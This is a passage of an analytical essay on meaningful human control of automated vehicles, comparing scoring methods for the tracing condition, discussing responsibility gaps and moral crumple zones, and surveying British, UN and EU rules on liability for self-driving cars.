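In their article on gaps in control, Calvert and colleagues found that drivers failed one part of the condition and designers failed the other. In effect, they applied the person-first rule without numbers. If they had turned the same judgements into ratings and used the cascade, they could have reached a much more favourable result. The cascade's order of calculation therefore looks like an oversight rather than a different theory of tracing.

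People in organisations routinely rely on each other's knowledge. A manufacturer might argue that this makes the cascade fairer to organisations, but the person-first rule allows for it too. If the designer explains the car's weakness to a manager who accepts responsibility for it, the manager's rating for C goes up, and the car's score may also rise. The responsibility gap remains if the designer tells nobody.

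The choice of rule also affects companies' incentives. Under the cascade, a company with expert engineers could improve its score by appointing an executive who accepts full responsibility but knows almost nothing about the software. Under the person-first rule, appointing her wouldn't improve the score until she learned about the software.

### What the ratings can support

The six-point scale is ordinal, so it ranks ratings but does not fix the distance between them. A score of 2 out of 5 does not mean that control is 40% traceable, and going from 1 to 2 may be a much bigger improvement than going from 4 to 5.

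Averages are unreliable on such a scale because they depend on how the grades are numbered. Suppose the best-placed person for vehicle X gets 2 for C and 5 for D, while the best-placed person for vehicle Y gets 3 for both. X has the higher average, 3.5 to 3. But if the six grades were numbered 0, 1, 2, 4, 4.5 and 5, the same judgements would put Y ahead, 4 to 3.5. Comparing the lower of each person's two ratings puts Y ahead under either numbering. Both scoring rules use only highest and lowest values, so in this respect they are sounder than the overtaking model, which adds tracking to tracing.

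Comparing the scores assumes that a 3 for understanding the system is worth the same as a 3 for understanding one's responsibility. The comparison means little unless each grade has a clear description of what a person at that level knows or can do.

Using the lowest value also hides differences in the other values. If C stays at 2, raising D from 2 to 5 leaves the final score unchanged. With the highest value, one overly generous rating may decide the result, and such a rating becomes more likely as a rater assesses more people.

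It is unclear who should do the rating. Verhagen and colleagues write that either the people involved or a third party can apply the cascade, before or after a system is in use. But people are poor judges of their own understanding. A driver who wrongly believes his car will brake for anything would probably give himself a high rating for C. An outsider can test what the driver knows but can't easily observe whether he feels responsible. Companies also have reasons to bias the ratings for D. A manufacturer seeking approval would want its designers to appear fully aware of their responsibility, but after a fatal crash its lawyers might want them to appear less aware of it.

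### What five experts thought

The only published outside discussion of the cascade seems to be an online focus group held by Verhagen and colleagues, who were interested in firefighting robots that would leave morally sensitive decisions to a human operator. In about an hour and a half, they put six deliberately provocative statements to five experts from engineering, law, human factors and computer science. All five had published on meaningful human control, so the panel was unlikely to be sceptical.

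Most experts considered the cascade valuable but imperfect, and none knew of a better way to quantify tracing. Some thought it missed aspects of tracing and would need adapting to each setting. The experts agreed that a rater should look at all the separate scores as well as the final one. They rejected a pass mark because the ratings are subjective and designers should aim for the highest score possible. One objected that a threshold is "a way of automating the decision".

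That advice is hard for an approval authority to follow, because it eventually has to say yes or no. It could still use the scores to decide what to investigate, and set firm requirements only for things it can test. One expert suggested testing an operator's understanding by asking what the robot will do in a certain situation, then running the situation and comparing the result with the answer. An authority could do the same with drivers in a simulator, for instance by asking whether the car will stop for a van on the hard shoulder that partly blocks the lane.

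Verhagen and colleagues also suggest counting how often an operator steps in when she should. If a robot makes 20 morally sensitive decisions it should have left to her, and she steps in on 15 of them, her hit rate is 75%. Two of the experts thought the hit rate mattered much more than how often she stepped in unnecessarily. Unnecessary interventions matter more on a motorway, where braking for no reason can cause a crash.

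Before drawing conclusions, the experts wanted to know why an operator had missed something. All of them took a miss caused by overload as a sign that control was lacking, and one said that the operator's capacity was lower than her responsibility. Another argued that if she could not have known that the situation was sensitive, she should not be held responsible, and the question becomes whether a designer should be.

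The focus group produced opinions about the method, not ratings of any vehicle. Nobody appears to have published a test of whether two people who rate the same vehicle separately reach the same score. Researchers could easily run one by having several raters assess the same set of vehicles from identical files, then measuring their agreement with a statistic such as Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance. George and colleagues used kappa in their simulator study, but to compare how two researchers had classified drivers' written comments. Until someone tests the cascade's scores for agreement between raters, a difference between a 2 and a 3 may reflect the rater as much as the vehicle. Santoni de Sio and colleagues acknowledge that they have applied their framework mostly in desk research and simulations, and call for trials on real roads.

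### Four properties instead of a score

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues tried to make the theory usable without scoring anything. Their group included engineers, computer scientists, philosophers and designers. They started from tracking and tracing, brainstormed ways of achieving them, and sorted the ideas into four properties that a system of people and AI should have:

1. It has an explicit moral operational design domain (moral ODD), and the AI stays within it.
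2. The people and the AI have appropriate and compatible representations of each other and of the situation.
3. Each person's responsibility matches their ability and authority to control the system.
4. There are explicit links between what the AI does and the actions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility.

An ordinary ODD covers the conditions in which a car can drive itself, and a moral ODD also covers those in which it ought to. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues compare this to a hammer, which can be used as a weapon but should not be. Similarly, driving past a school at 50 km/h as the children are leaving might be well within the software's technical limits, but somebody should decide in advance whether it is acceptable.

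The second property is mutual understanding. The driver needs to know what the car can do and which tasks are his, and the car needs a workable model of what he wants and can manage. The imaginary car in Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues' example does badly on this property because it cannot check whether the driver is awake.

Both scoring rules can give a car the top score even when the third property fails for its driver. Suppose the motorway car's maker also employs a safety manager who gets 5 for both C and D. The car now scores 5 under either rule, because one person fully meets the tracing condition. But the driver still gets 1 for C, and he may still take the blame for a crash he could not have prevented. The third property fails for him however well-informed the manager is, so it is a better test for moral crumple zones than either scoring rule.

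The fourth property is closest to tracing itself. As George and colleagues point out, it applies both before and after an event, so people should be aware of their responsibility beforehand and an investigator should be able to connect an outcome to them afterwards.

The properties have no scale, and words such as "appropriate" leave much to judgement. George and colleagues turned parts of the second, third and fourth properties into questions for drivers. They left out the first because the two ways of sharing the steering they compared had the same moral ODD. They warn that their questions cover only isolated aspects of each property.

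### A map of the whole system

Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, takes a broader approach that could apply to any autonomous system. He reviewed work on weapons, driving and healthcare, compared meaningful human control with five related ideas, and derived nine principles. Most of them, including tracking, tracing and the distinction between proximal and distal control, appear in the earlier Delft work. He adds redundancy, meaning a backup in case control fails, which he says the theory had lacked.

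From these principles Calvert drew a general map. At its centre are the technology and its user, with a remote supervisor close by. Around them are the designers, the people who train users, and the physical surroundings, and further out are regulators, government and society. Arrows show how one part can change another, for instance through a software update or a new law. To adapt the map to a particular system, an analyst works through five steps:

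1. Identify the parts of the system and whether each is proximal or distal.
2. Work out who or what can operate the technology directly, and how they can improve.
3. Identify who can influence it from further away, and what changes they could realistically make.
4. For tracing, follow the chain of control from each person to the technology, and check their knowledge, their ability and any backup.
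5. For tracking, establish whose reasons the system should respond to and where designers have built them in.

Calvert calls the result guidance, not a process to follow blindly. It has no scoring rule, and he says research on measuring meaningful human control is still under way and specific to each field. The last step in his suggested procedure for adapting the framework to a new field is to check the result with regulators, practitioners and others concerned. The paper does not report such a check for vehicles.

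He also says the cascade gives "a tangible score for the presence of MHC" (meaningful human control). That claims too much, because the cascade measures only tracing. Even if a safety manager understands a car perfectly and accepts full responsibility for it, the car could still fail to respond to the reasons that matter.

### What an approval authority could learn

An authority deciding whether to allow a vehicle on the road could use these methods for different purposes.

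| Method | What it produces | What it could tell the authority | What the authority would still need to find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation cascade | A score out of 5 | Which aspect of tracing is weakest, if it sees the separate ratings | Whether any one person meets both parts |
| Person-first rule | A score out of 5 and the person it depends on | Whether somebody meets both parts, and who | Whether the driver is answerable for things he cannot control |
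| Four properties of Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues | A checklist | Whether responsibility matches ability, and whether the ODD has moral limits | How serious each shortcoming is |
| Framework of Calvert | A map of people, organisations and influences | Who can change the vehicle after approval, and what backup exists | How well each person performs their part |

An authority could use the map to find the people, rate each of them for C and D, and then apply the third property to everyone who might be blamed. It should ask for the evidence behind each rating, such as test results or interviews, and repeat the exercise after major software updates.

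The list should also include its own officials. In their article on gaps in control, Calvert and colleagues suggest that approval authorities may be subject to the tracing condition because they help decide which vehicles reach the road. Calvert makes a similar point about people who certify autonomous systems. An official who takes full responsibility for an approval but relies entirely on the manufacturer's account of the software would get 5 for D and perhaps 1 for C, the same ratings as the driver who thought his car would brake for anything.

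## Does tracing make moral responsibility fair?

Suppose an approval authority has rated the people behind a new car and found a safety manager who fully meets the tracing condition. If the car later kills a cyclist, the rating tells the authority whom to question, but it takes a further argument to show that people can fairly blame her. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, write that the direct goal of the tracing condition is a fair distribution of blame, which avoids both scapegoats and impunity. Together with the earlier Delft papers, their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

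1. People can fairly blame someone for a harm only if she had enough control over it and knew enough about it, or should have known.
2. Tracing finds a person who had both the control and the knowledge. If there is no such person, designers and regulators can create one beforehand through training, information and clear roles.
3. So when a traceable system causes harm, there is somebody to answer for it.
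4. Tracing also identifies the people who lacked control or knowledge, so others need not blame them.
5. A traceable system therefore leaves no harm unanswered and no one unfairly blamed.

### Guidance control

The first step comes from a theory of responsibility that the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza published in 1998. They argued that a person can be responsible for an action even if earlier causes fully explain it, but that she needs "guidance control" over the action, which depends on the process by which she decided.

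That process has to respond to reasons, meaning that in a wide enough range of situations, a strong reason to act differently would lead her to do so. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an agoraphobic man who knows he ought to go out and help someone in the street, but whose phobia makes this extremely difficult. He lacks guidance control because he recognises the reason but cannot act on it.

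The process also has to be the person's own, which rules out brainwashing and similar manipulation. Fischer and Ravizza think a person makes it her own by taking responsibility for it. She does this when she sees that her decisions affect the world and that others may praise or blame her for those effects, and has formed both views from her evidence in an appropriate way. Someone who knowingly settles an important question by tossing a coin still owns the decision.

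Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended the theory by treating an automated system as part of the process through which people act. Responding to reasons became the tracking condition, and ownership became the tracing condition. The coin example also has a parallel in automated driving. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that people can fairly blame a manager who puts a car on the road while knowing that nobody can sufficiently predict or explain its behaviour. She could foresee that she was gambling with other people's safety, even though she could not predict the particular crash. This argument is probably the best Delft answer to Matthias, who thought that unpredictable machines leave nobody responsible.

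Fischer and Ravizza's two conditions apply to a single person, but the Delft theory's extension loses this link by allowing a car to track one person's reasons while another person satisfies the tracing condition. For example, an engineer might know that a car fails to detect stationary vehicles and accept that injured people may hold her to account. She asks twice for a delay, but her manager releases the car anyway. She meets both halves of the tracing condition as the 2018 article states it, because both are about understanding. But she had no power to stop the release, so blaming her for a crash would violate step 1.

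Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's later wording partly fixes this. They require both moral awareness of one's role and the "capacity to comply with" it. They concede in a footnote that blaming developers is more controversial than blaming managers, because developers have less say. The argument for fairness depends on this stronger requirement that the person who understands the danger can also do something about it.

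### Four kinds of responsibility gap

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also argue that the phrase "responsibility gap" obscures four separate problems, which are gaps in four kinds of responsibility. Culpability is blame for wrongdoing. Moral accountability is the everyday duty to explain one's reasons to other people. Public accountability is an official's duty to explain her conduct to a body that can question and judge her. Active responsibility is the forward-looking duty to prevent harm and promote values that society shares.

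The table gives a driving example of a gap in each, with an assessment of how far tracing could close it.

| Gap | Driving example | What tracing could do |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | A car hits a cyclist in a crash that was avoidable, but the driver, carmaker, software supplier and data company each have a good excuse | Close the gap, if it ensures that somebody has the knowledge and power to prevent such crashes |
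| Moral accountability | A cyclist asks a car's owner why it passed so close, and neither she nor its engineers can explain | Narrow the gap, since people could at least explain their own choices |
| Public accountability | Councillors ask why driverless taxis may use a street beside a school, and the official has only the company's word that it is safe | Narrow the gap, if the official learns enough to judge for herself |
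| Active responsibility | A manager sincerely believes that her job is to make travel comfortable and that cyclists' safety is somebody else's job | Help the most, because training and clear roles can work before anyone is hurt |

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci believe that tracing helps with all four. The original condition is too weak for that, because it requires only one suitable person anywhere in the design or use of the system. A well-informed engineer at the carmaker would satisfy it, but she can't fulfil the official's duty to answer to the council. Their 2021 article therefore requires everyone who has a duty to explain to have the ability and motivation to do so. In government, that includes civil servants as well as their private contractors. This is a better standard, though far more people have to meet it.

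Tracing is not enough for accountability. An official who fully understands driverless taxis may still have no right to see a company's data, and councillors may have no power to question the company. Engineers may be able to explain why they chose certain training data but not why a network made a car swerve.

Gaps in active responsibility take two forms. Some people don't know they have a duty, like the manager in the table. Others know their duty but lack the skill or motivation to carry it out, like a test driver who has been told to watch the road but can't keep his mind on it after dozens of uneventful trips. Telling people about their duties helps only the first group. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci hope for something like aviation's safety culture, which took many years to develop.

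They are most worried about culpability gaps for practical reasons. People who can always excuse themselves have less incentive to be careful, and injured people are less likely to receive compensation. Those who find nobody to blame may also look for a scapegoat.

### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines how blame falls on the person nearest to an automated system when it fails. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the reputations of the technology and the people who built and managed it, at the expense of an operator who had little control.

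One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open, and cooling water drained away. The operators mistakenly thought there was too much water and shut off the remaining emergency pumps. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level the operators needed to know, and workers had been following instructions to test valves in a way that saved the managers time and money. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on "human error" in a front-page headline.

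Another is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors, so the autopilot switched off, and one of the pilots pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. The angle became so steep that the computer treated the readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning returned. The manufacturer, Airbus, had already begun replacing sensors of this type, but American news coverage focused on the pilots.

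Elish thinks the way regulators certify autopilots encourages this. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the handover goes wrong, no certificate covers the failure, and the pilot is the only part of the system left to blame. A level 3 car that issues its take-over request on time could leave its driver in the same position.

Not every accident produces a moral crumple zone. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave several patients massive overdoses because of a software error, and the press blamed the computer. Its operators could detect the malfunction only when patients reported pain. The accidents also became public only after months of inquiries, when investigators had already attributed the fault to the manufacturer. Elish concludes that crumple zones are most likely to form soon after a highly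 publicised accident.

Within days of the highly publicised Tempe crash, the city's police chief said that Uber would probably not be at fault and that charges against the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, were possible. The crash is a difficult case for the concept of a moral crumple zone because Vasquez had enough time to prevent it if she had been watching the road, so she had more control than the pilots of Flight 447 had in practice. But the operators at Three Mile Island also made real mistakes. A person can deserve some blame and still be in a moral crumple zone if she also absorbs the blame that other people deserve.

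Tracing can help defend such a person by directing attention to what she could realistically have known and done, and to the managers who decided to leave her alone in the car. But step 4 of the argument also assumes that people will stop blaming her once the facts are known. Elish, however, found that the story of operator error at Three Mile Island persisted despite expert reports showing that the causes were more complicated.

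### Does every harm need someone to blame?

Friedman's *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)* distinguishes people who doubt that responsibility gaps exist, people who believe they exist but aren't very concerned, and people who think they are a serious problem. If either of the first two groups is right, the promise that someone will be responsible for every harm is less valuable than it sounds.

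In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Tigard argues that there is no responsibility gap because moral responsibility is a flexible practice, which people can adapt to new technologies as they have to other changes. That may be true in the long run, but Elish's cases suggest that people often adapt it badly at first, by blaming whoever is nearest.

Johannes Himmelreich reached a similar conclusion about autonomous weapons in 2019 with a different argument. He rejected the usual assumption behind the responsibility gap, that commanders do not control whether such a weapon inflicts harm. In road traffic, the counterpart of the commander might be a fleet manager who doesn't steer any of her taxis but can keep them all in the depot. This objection hardly threatens the Delft theory, which also covers control further up the chain. It suggests only that such control may be more common than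 talk of gaps implies.

Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, who wrote about military robots in 2016, accept that there will be responsibility gaps but deny that they are new. As Santoni de Sio and Mecacci report their argument, bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone involved took reasonable precautions, and people accept that nobody is to blame. The same can hold for robots, provided that society reduces both the total risk and the risk to each person, and sets the tolerated rate of failure as low as technology allows.

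Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that this assumes what is in dispute. Engineers have established standards of reasonable care for bridges, but nobody has settled what reasonable care means for a system whose behaviour depends on its manufacturer, programmers and users together. They also worry that engineers, by deciding what technology allows, would set the standard for excusing themselves. They point out that courts used to defer to doctors on what counts as medical negligence, but have been moving away from this because professional opinion can be biased or too conservative.

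These are good reasons to involve the public in setting the standard, but they do not show that anyone deserves blame when a company has met a fair standard and someone is hurt anyway. If a child falls from a footbridge directly in front of a carefully tested car, there may be no wrongdoer, even if the car's safety manager fully satisfies the tracing condition. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci accept that some culpability gaps are unavoidable and morally acceptable, so step 3 can at most ensure that somebody answers for harms that people could reasonably have avoided.

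In 2022 Peter Königs questioned whether responsibility gaps would matter even if they occurred. The practical worries about incentives and compensation seem weaker than they first appear, because regulators can withdraw permits and insurers can pay victims without anyone finding a culprit. But many injured people and their families also want an explanation, which insurance can't provide. This suggests that gaps in accountability may matter more than gaps in blame.

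Danaher, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, goes further and argues that some gaps are welcome. People sometimes face choices in which every option wrongs somebody. Delegating such a choice to a machine could spare them the heavy burden of making it, if society accepts that nobody is fully responsible for the result. For instance, if a car's brakes fail and the car chooses between hitting a cyclist and hitting a pedestrian, the driver is spared a split-second choice for which she might never forgive herself.

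In driving, though, the choice may only move to someone else. An engineer who writes a rule for such emergencies has months to think and colleagues to consult, so people have more reason to expect a justification from her than from a panicking driver. Her burden may still be lighter, since she doesn't know who will be hurt. More importantly, Danaher's argument covers only tragic choices, and nobody at Uber faced one in deciding whether to check the videos of its operators.

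Writing about opaque AI in healthcare, Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby propose that those involved voluntarily take on some responsibility for harms for which they are not strictly blameworthy. A car company could do this after an unavoidable crash by explaining what happened, apologising and changing the car. The proposal is attractive when the volunteers profit from the system and can change it. It would be much less fair to treat a driver as having volunteered because he pressed "accept" on a screen, if his car would not drive itself otherwise.

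### Many hands

Organisations had responsibility gaps long before they used learning machines. When many people contribute to an outcome, it may be impossible to find one who had enough control and knowledge to deserve blame for all of it. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands. Automated driving makes it worse by adding suppliers, data companies and software teams to the people who already shape what happens on the road.

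The problem has two versions, and tracing handles one better than the other. Suppose a car hits a cyclist at dusk because of three decisions. A supplier chose a camera that works poorly in low light, the perception team set a high threshold for recognising objects, and a manager extended the ODD to cover dusk. Any one of them could have prevented the crash by deciding differently, so each had some control over it, but none knew what the others had done. Tracing offers a sensible remedy, which is to give someone an overview of all three decisions and the authority to change one.

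Now suppose that three reviewers notice the danger but say nothing, and that the company would have delayed the release only if at least two of them had objected. None of them could have prevented the crash alone, so on a strict reading of step 1, it would be unfair to blame any of them for the crash. People can still blame each reviewer for staying silent. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci make a similar point with a pollution example from Ibo van de Poel and colleagues. It would probably make little sense to hold individuals legally liable for their tiny shares of the pollution, but others may still criticise them for polluting.

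Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add a duty to check, which can connect the responsibilities of the many people involved. Before take-off, a pilot should check that his aircraft will let him do what he ought to do in an emergency. If he could have checked and didn't, he may be responsible for a later crash even though he was helpless by then. But he has to rely on mechanics, inspectors and designers for much of this checking, and if they failed him, responsibility traces back to them. Designers also owe him a system that he can check without undue difficulty. A car owner can look at her tyres but has no comparable way of inspecting a neural network, so much more of the duty to check falls on the manufacturer.

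Appointing one person to oversee everything creates a different danger. A company might train a "responsibility officer" until she understands the car thoroughly, have her sign a statement accepting accountability, and give her no power to delay a release. She would be a scapegoat despite her expertise. In their article on gaps in control, Calvert and colleagues warn that declaring someone to be in control does not enable her to control anything. An investigator could ask whether the officer had the power and time to stop the release, and whether she would have kept her job if she had. If the answers are no, her employer had put her in a moral crumple zone.

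### If a company denies its responsibility

In their analysis of three crashes, Calvert and colleagues counted carmakers' disclaimers as evidence that designers fail the tracing condition. This raises a problem within the theory, because if responsibility depends on being traceable, a company could reduce its responsibility, and the blame on its managers, by refusing to acknowledge that a crash could be their fault.

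A defender of the theory could reply that failing the tracing condition does not excuse the company. It means that the car is not under meaningful human control and perhaps should not be on the road, which may itself be the company's fault. This reply is reasonable, but if people can fairly blame a company for a system that fails the condition, then tracing is not necessary for fair blame.

A better solution depends on whether the second half of the condition requires a person to actually recognise that others may hold her to account, or only to be capable of recognising it. The Delft texts support both readings. The 2018 definition covers a person who "understands or is in the position to understand" her accountability, which clearly includes capacity. But later in the same article, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven write that a weapon may be outside meaningful human control if commanders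 "do not perceive the ownership of these actions". Requiring actual recognition is closer to Fischer and Ravizza's theory, in which the agent has to see herself as open to praise and blame.

Blaming people should be fair if they were able to recognise their responsibility, even if they didn't. We don't excuse a drunk driver for sincerely believing that drink-driving is his own business if he could have known better, and we shouldn't excuse a company's managers for the same reason. Their disclaimers may even count against them, because people seldom disclaim a responsibility they have never considered. Managers who expected blame but thought it would be illegitimate would hold a mistaken moral opinion, and adults with access to the relevant facts are usually responsible for their moral opinions.

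Capacity must include a fair chance to see one's own part in a crash, as well as the intelligence to work it out. A junior programmer whose employer has always taught her that only drivers are responsible for crashes may not have had that chance, while an executive who approved the disclaimer and read the crash reports did. If someone is ignorant because she chose not to look, for instance by cancelling a safety study that might have revealed problems, her responsibility traces back to that choice, as the drunk driver's traces back to his first drink.

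Whether people actually recognise their responsibility still matters for preventing harm, because an engineer who could recognise hers but never does is unlikely to act. A regulator deciding whether a car is safe to approve should therefore ask what people at the company do recognise, while an investigator deciding whether blame is fair should ask what a person could reasonably have recognised.

This distinction changes the conclusions about some earlier cases. In the motorway example, the engineer knew that the software missed stationary vehicles, but it never occurred to her that she might be responsible for a crash. If nothing prevented her from realising this, others can fairly blame her, so the gap is in active responsibility rather than culpability. Likewise, carmakers' disclaimers are some evidence that their staff lack the motivation to prevent crashes, but hardly any evidence that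 the staff cannot fairly be blamed.

### How much blame each person deserves

Even a perfect list of responsible people would not show how much blame each deserves. Santoni de Sio and colleagues leave that question to further philosophical, cultural and social considerations.

That is an honest limitation, but it undermines step 5. Blame can be unfair because it falls on the wrong person or because there is too much of it. In the Tempe case, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think that at least three parties bear some responsibility. Vasquez could have intervened, Uber chose to test unfinished features on public roads, and Arizona's authorities allowed the tests to attract technology companies. The two researchers attribute some culpability to Uber and the state "prima facie", meaning unless further facts excuse them, but do not say how it compares with Vasquez's.

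Several considerations could help with the comparison, such as how easily each party could have prevented the crash, how much each knew, and how far each fell short of its duties. They do not all support the same conclusion. Vasquez had the most direct chance to save Elaine Herzberg, but only for a few seconds. Uber's managers were much further from the event, but had months to act and many more ways to do so. Tracing supplies these facts but does not settle who is more to blame. Someone who gives most weight to the last chance to prevent a harm will blame Vasquez more, while someone who gives most weight to power over the whole operation will blame Uber more.

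Blaming one person more does not require blaming another less. If two people each leave a gate open and a child wanders through both onto a railway line, each is fully at fault for their own carelessness. Similarly, people can blame Uber's managers severely without blaming Vasquez any less for looking away from the road. Compensation does have to be divided, because the injured person's loss is limited and somebody has to decide who pays which part.

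## How the law assigns responsibility along the chain

A court has to divide compensation even when nobody can agree on how to divide the blame. Other officials have to decide whom to punish for a crash and whether the vehicles involved may stay on the road. Legal systems keep these decisions apart:

- In a criminal trial, the prosecutor has to prove beyond reasonable doubt that someone committed an offence, which usually means showing that she was personally at fault.
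- In a civil case, an injured person claims money. The standard of proof is lower, and some rules make a person or company pay without any fault.
- A regulator checks whether a company is meeting its continuing duties, and can order changes or withdraw a permit before anyone gets hurt.

One crash can therefore have very different legal consequences for the people and companies involved. After the Tempe crash, only the operator received a criminal sentence, while Uber paid a settlement.

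Criminal law is the closest of the three to tracing, because both require a person who knew enough and could have acted differently. Civil liability can be much further from tracing. In Florida, someone who lends her car may have to pay for the borrower's careless driving, even if she was asleep at home.

A hypothetical crash makes it easier to compare countries' laws. A car with a level 3 feature is driving itself along a motorway at 100 km/h. The road authority has let the lane markings wear away on one stretch, and the car's camera loses the lane. The car issues a take-over request only four seconds before it hits a motorcyclist in the next lane. The man in the driver's seat is watching a film on the car's built-in screen. He looks up but does not touch the wheel before the crash.

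### Britain: named roles for a car that drives itself

The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* sets out in advance who will be responsible for a self-driving car. The government may authorise a car only if it can drive safely and legally without a person monitoring the car or the road in order to intervene. A level 2 car fails this test because it needs a supervising driver, so the driver remains liable.

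Every authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", most likely its manufacturer or software developer. The entity has general responsibility for keeping the car driving safely and legally, and it must be competent, of good repute and financially sound. Its name goes on a public register, so an investigator knows which company to approach first.

Under the Act, a car commits a traffic infraction if it does something that would be an offence for a human driver. Officials must assume that nothing can be proved about the imaginary driver's state of mind. They can then fine the entity, order it to prevent similar infractions, make it compensate other road users or suspend the car's authorisation. The entity answers for the infraction because of the role it accepted, even if nobody at the company foresaw it or an investigator could not trace it to a particular person.

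The Act's offences of misleading regulators are much closer to tracing. A company commits a crime if it gives the government false safety information or withholds information it has to provide. Individuals face up to five years in prison, or up to 14 if accurate information would have revealed a heightened risk of a certain kind of dangerous incident and such an incident then kills or seriously injures someone. Senior managers are also guilty of the basic offence if they consented to or connived in it.

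The government may require a company to nominate someone to be responsible for this information. If the company breaks the rules, the nominee is guilty too, unless she proves that she took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence. This gives her a strong reason to learn what the company knows. It could also make her a scapegoat if her employer keeps her away from the engineers. She must consent to the nomination, which offers some protection, though an employee may find it hard to refuse.

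### The user-in-charge and the take-over request

While the feature is driving, the person in the driver's seat becomes a "user-in-charge". He must still hold a licence and be sober, but he does not commit an offence if the car speeds or drives carelessly. The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025) explains that he must stay awake but need not watch the road. He may use the car's built-in screen, which switches off when he has to take over, but not his mobile phone.

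A take-over request, which the Act calls a "transition demand", starts a transition period. This period must give the driver enough time to prepare and take control, and the car must keep driving safely until it ends. The car must then alert the driver again and, if there is still no response, deal safely with the situation. Once the transition period ends, the driver is generally legally responsible for how the car is driven, even without having taken control.

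In the invented crash, the man would almost certainly be immune from prosecution for the way the car was driven. The Act does not specify the length of the transition period, but the UN regulation on level 3 lane-keeping systems sets a minimum of ten seconds, and he had four. If the car had allowed ten seconds and the crash had come after twelve, he would lose his immunity, unless the crash happened because the car failed to deal safely with his lack of response, for example by continuing at full speed.

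If he had taken the wheel after three seconds and still hit the motorcyclist, a court would ask whether a careful and competent driver could have avoided the crash from that position. This rule fits the evidence on take-overs well, because drivers often regain control while the danger is still growing.

The deadline fits that evidence less well. Some of Eriksson and Stanton's drivers needed far longer than ten seconds, so a fixed ten-second period would make some people responsible before they were ready to drive. The Department for Transport has asked whether the period should vary with the situation or the user. The man also has to prove that he was a user-in-charge and that the period had not ended, which he could hardly do without the car's log.

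### Operators, inspectors and what is in force

A journey without a user-in-charge needs a licensed operator, usually the company that runs the fleet. The operator is responsible for detecting and responding to problems during the journey. It may hire another firm to provide remote staff, but the Department for Transport says the operator would keep ultimate legal responsibility. The operator would therefore share responsibility if a remote assistant gave a wrong answer. Anyone who uses a vehicle with neither a driver nor licensed oversight commits an offence, with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment if the vehicle kills someone.

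The Act also provides for inspectors who, like air accident investigators, examine the causes of incidents without establishing blame or liability. Separately, regulators can require a company's staff to answer questions. Prosecutors generally cannot use the answers against the person who gave them, except in cases about misleading regulators and a few related offences. This protection probably makes people more willing to describe their own mistakes.

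Most of this is still planned as of December 2026. The government cannot authorise a car until a statement of safety principles has taken effect. Lightwood (2026) told Parliament in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* that it would receive the statement for approval in 2027. The full system should follow by late 2027, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses* (2026). Until then, nobody in Britain can be a user-in-charge.

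One part of the Act, a permit scheme for automated passenger services, took effect on 15 May 2026. Popa (2026), in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, reports that Uber and the British company Wayve used ordinary private hire licences instead of this scheme when they began carrying paying passengers in London in September. A driver sits in every car, ready to intervene, and stays legally responsible even while the software is driving. Both companies have far more influence over what the car does than the driver has, so the driver could become a moral crumple zone if the software failed suddenly.

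The permit scheme also gives a local authority some control. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) explains that the national government issues the permits but needs the consent of Transport for London, the city's transport authority. San Diego's transit agency had asked for a similar local say. But the consent is a single decision, and Transport for London has no say in whether companies may test their cars on its streets. The committee wants the city to grant the permits instead of the national government.

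### UN rules on who may sell and who must drive

Many countries rely on vehicle regulations negotiated at the United Nations. These regulations determine whether a manufacturer may sell a vehicle, but do not cover who goes to prison or pays damages after a crash.

The new UN regulation on automated driving systems, adopted in June 2026, should take effect in early 2027. According to the British government's *Automated vehicles: statement of safety principles consultation* (2026), it requires a system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The manufacturer must also present a safety case, maintain a safety management system and report on how its vehicles perform in use. These duties should help with tracing, because the manufacturer has to write down its evidence and assumptions before the car goes on sale. The Department for Transport noted that the draft set no minimum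 time for a take-over and left manufacturers to justify their own.

Level 2 systems come under other rules, including UN Regulation 171, and the driver stays responsible throughout. *Tesla Assisted Driving* (Salisbury, 2026) reports that Tesla has renamed Full Self-Driving "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe, where it is seeking wider approval. The new name describes the driver's legal position much better. Britain's Act makes it an offence to market a car in a way that could mislead people into thinking it can drive itself.

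Older treaties seemed to require a human driver in every vehicle. Since 2022, an amendment to the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic has let an automated driving system satisfy that requirement if it complies with the relevant technical rules and national law. National legislators still decide who is liable.

### Product liability in the European Union

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. Under the directive, a manufacturer must compensate people injured by its defective product, even if the manufacturer was not careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

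The directive counts software as a product, whether it comes with the car or arrives later as an update. The developer of a defective driving program can therefore be liable alongside the carmaker. A court may consider how a product's ability to learn after its sale affects its safety. A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. It loses that defence if the defect comes from an update under its control, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety.

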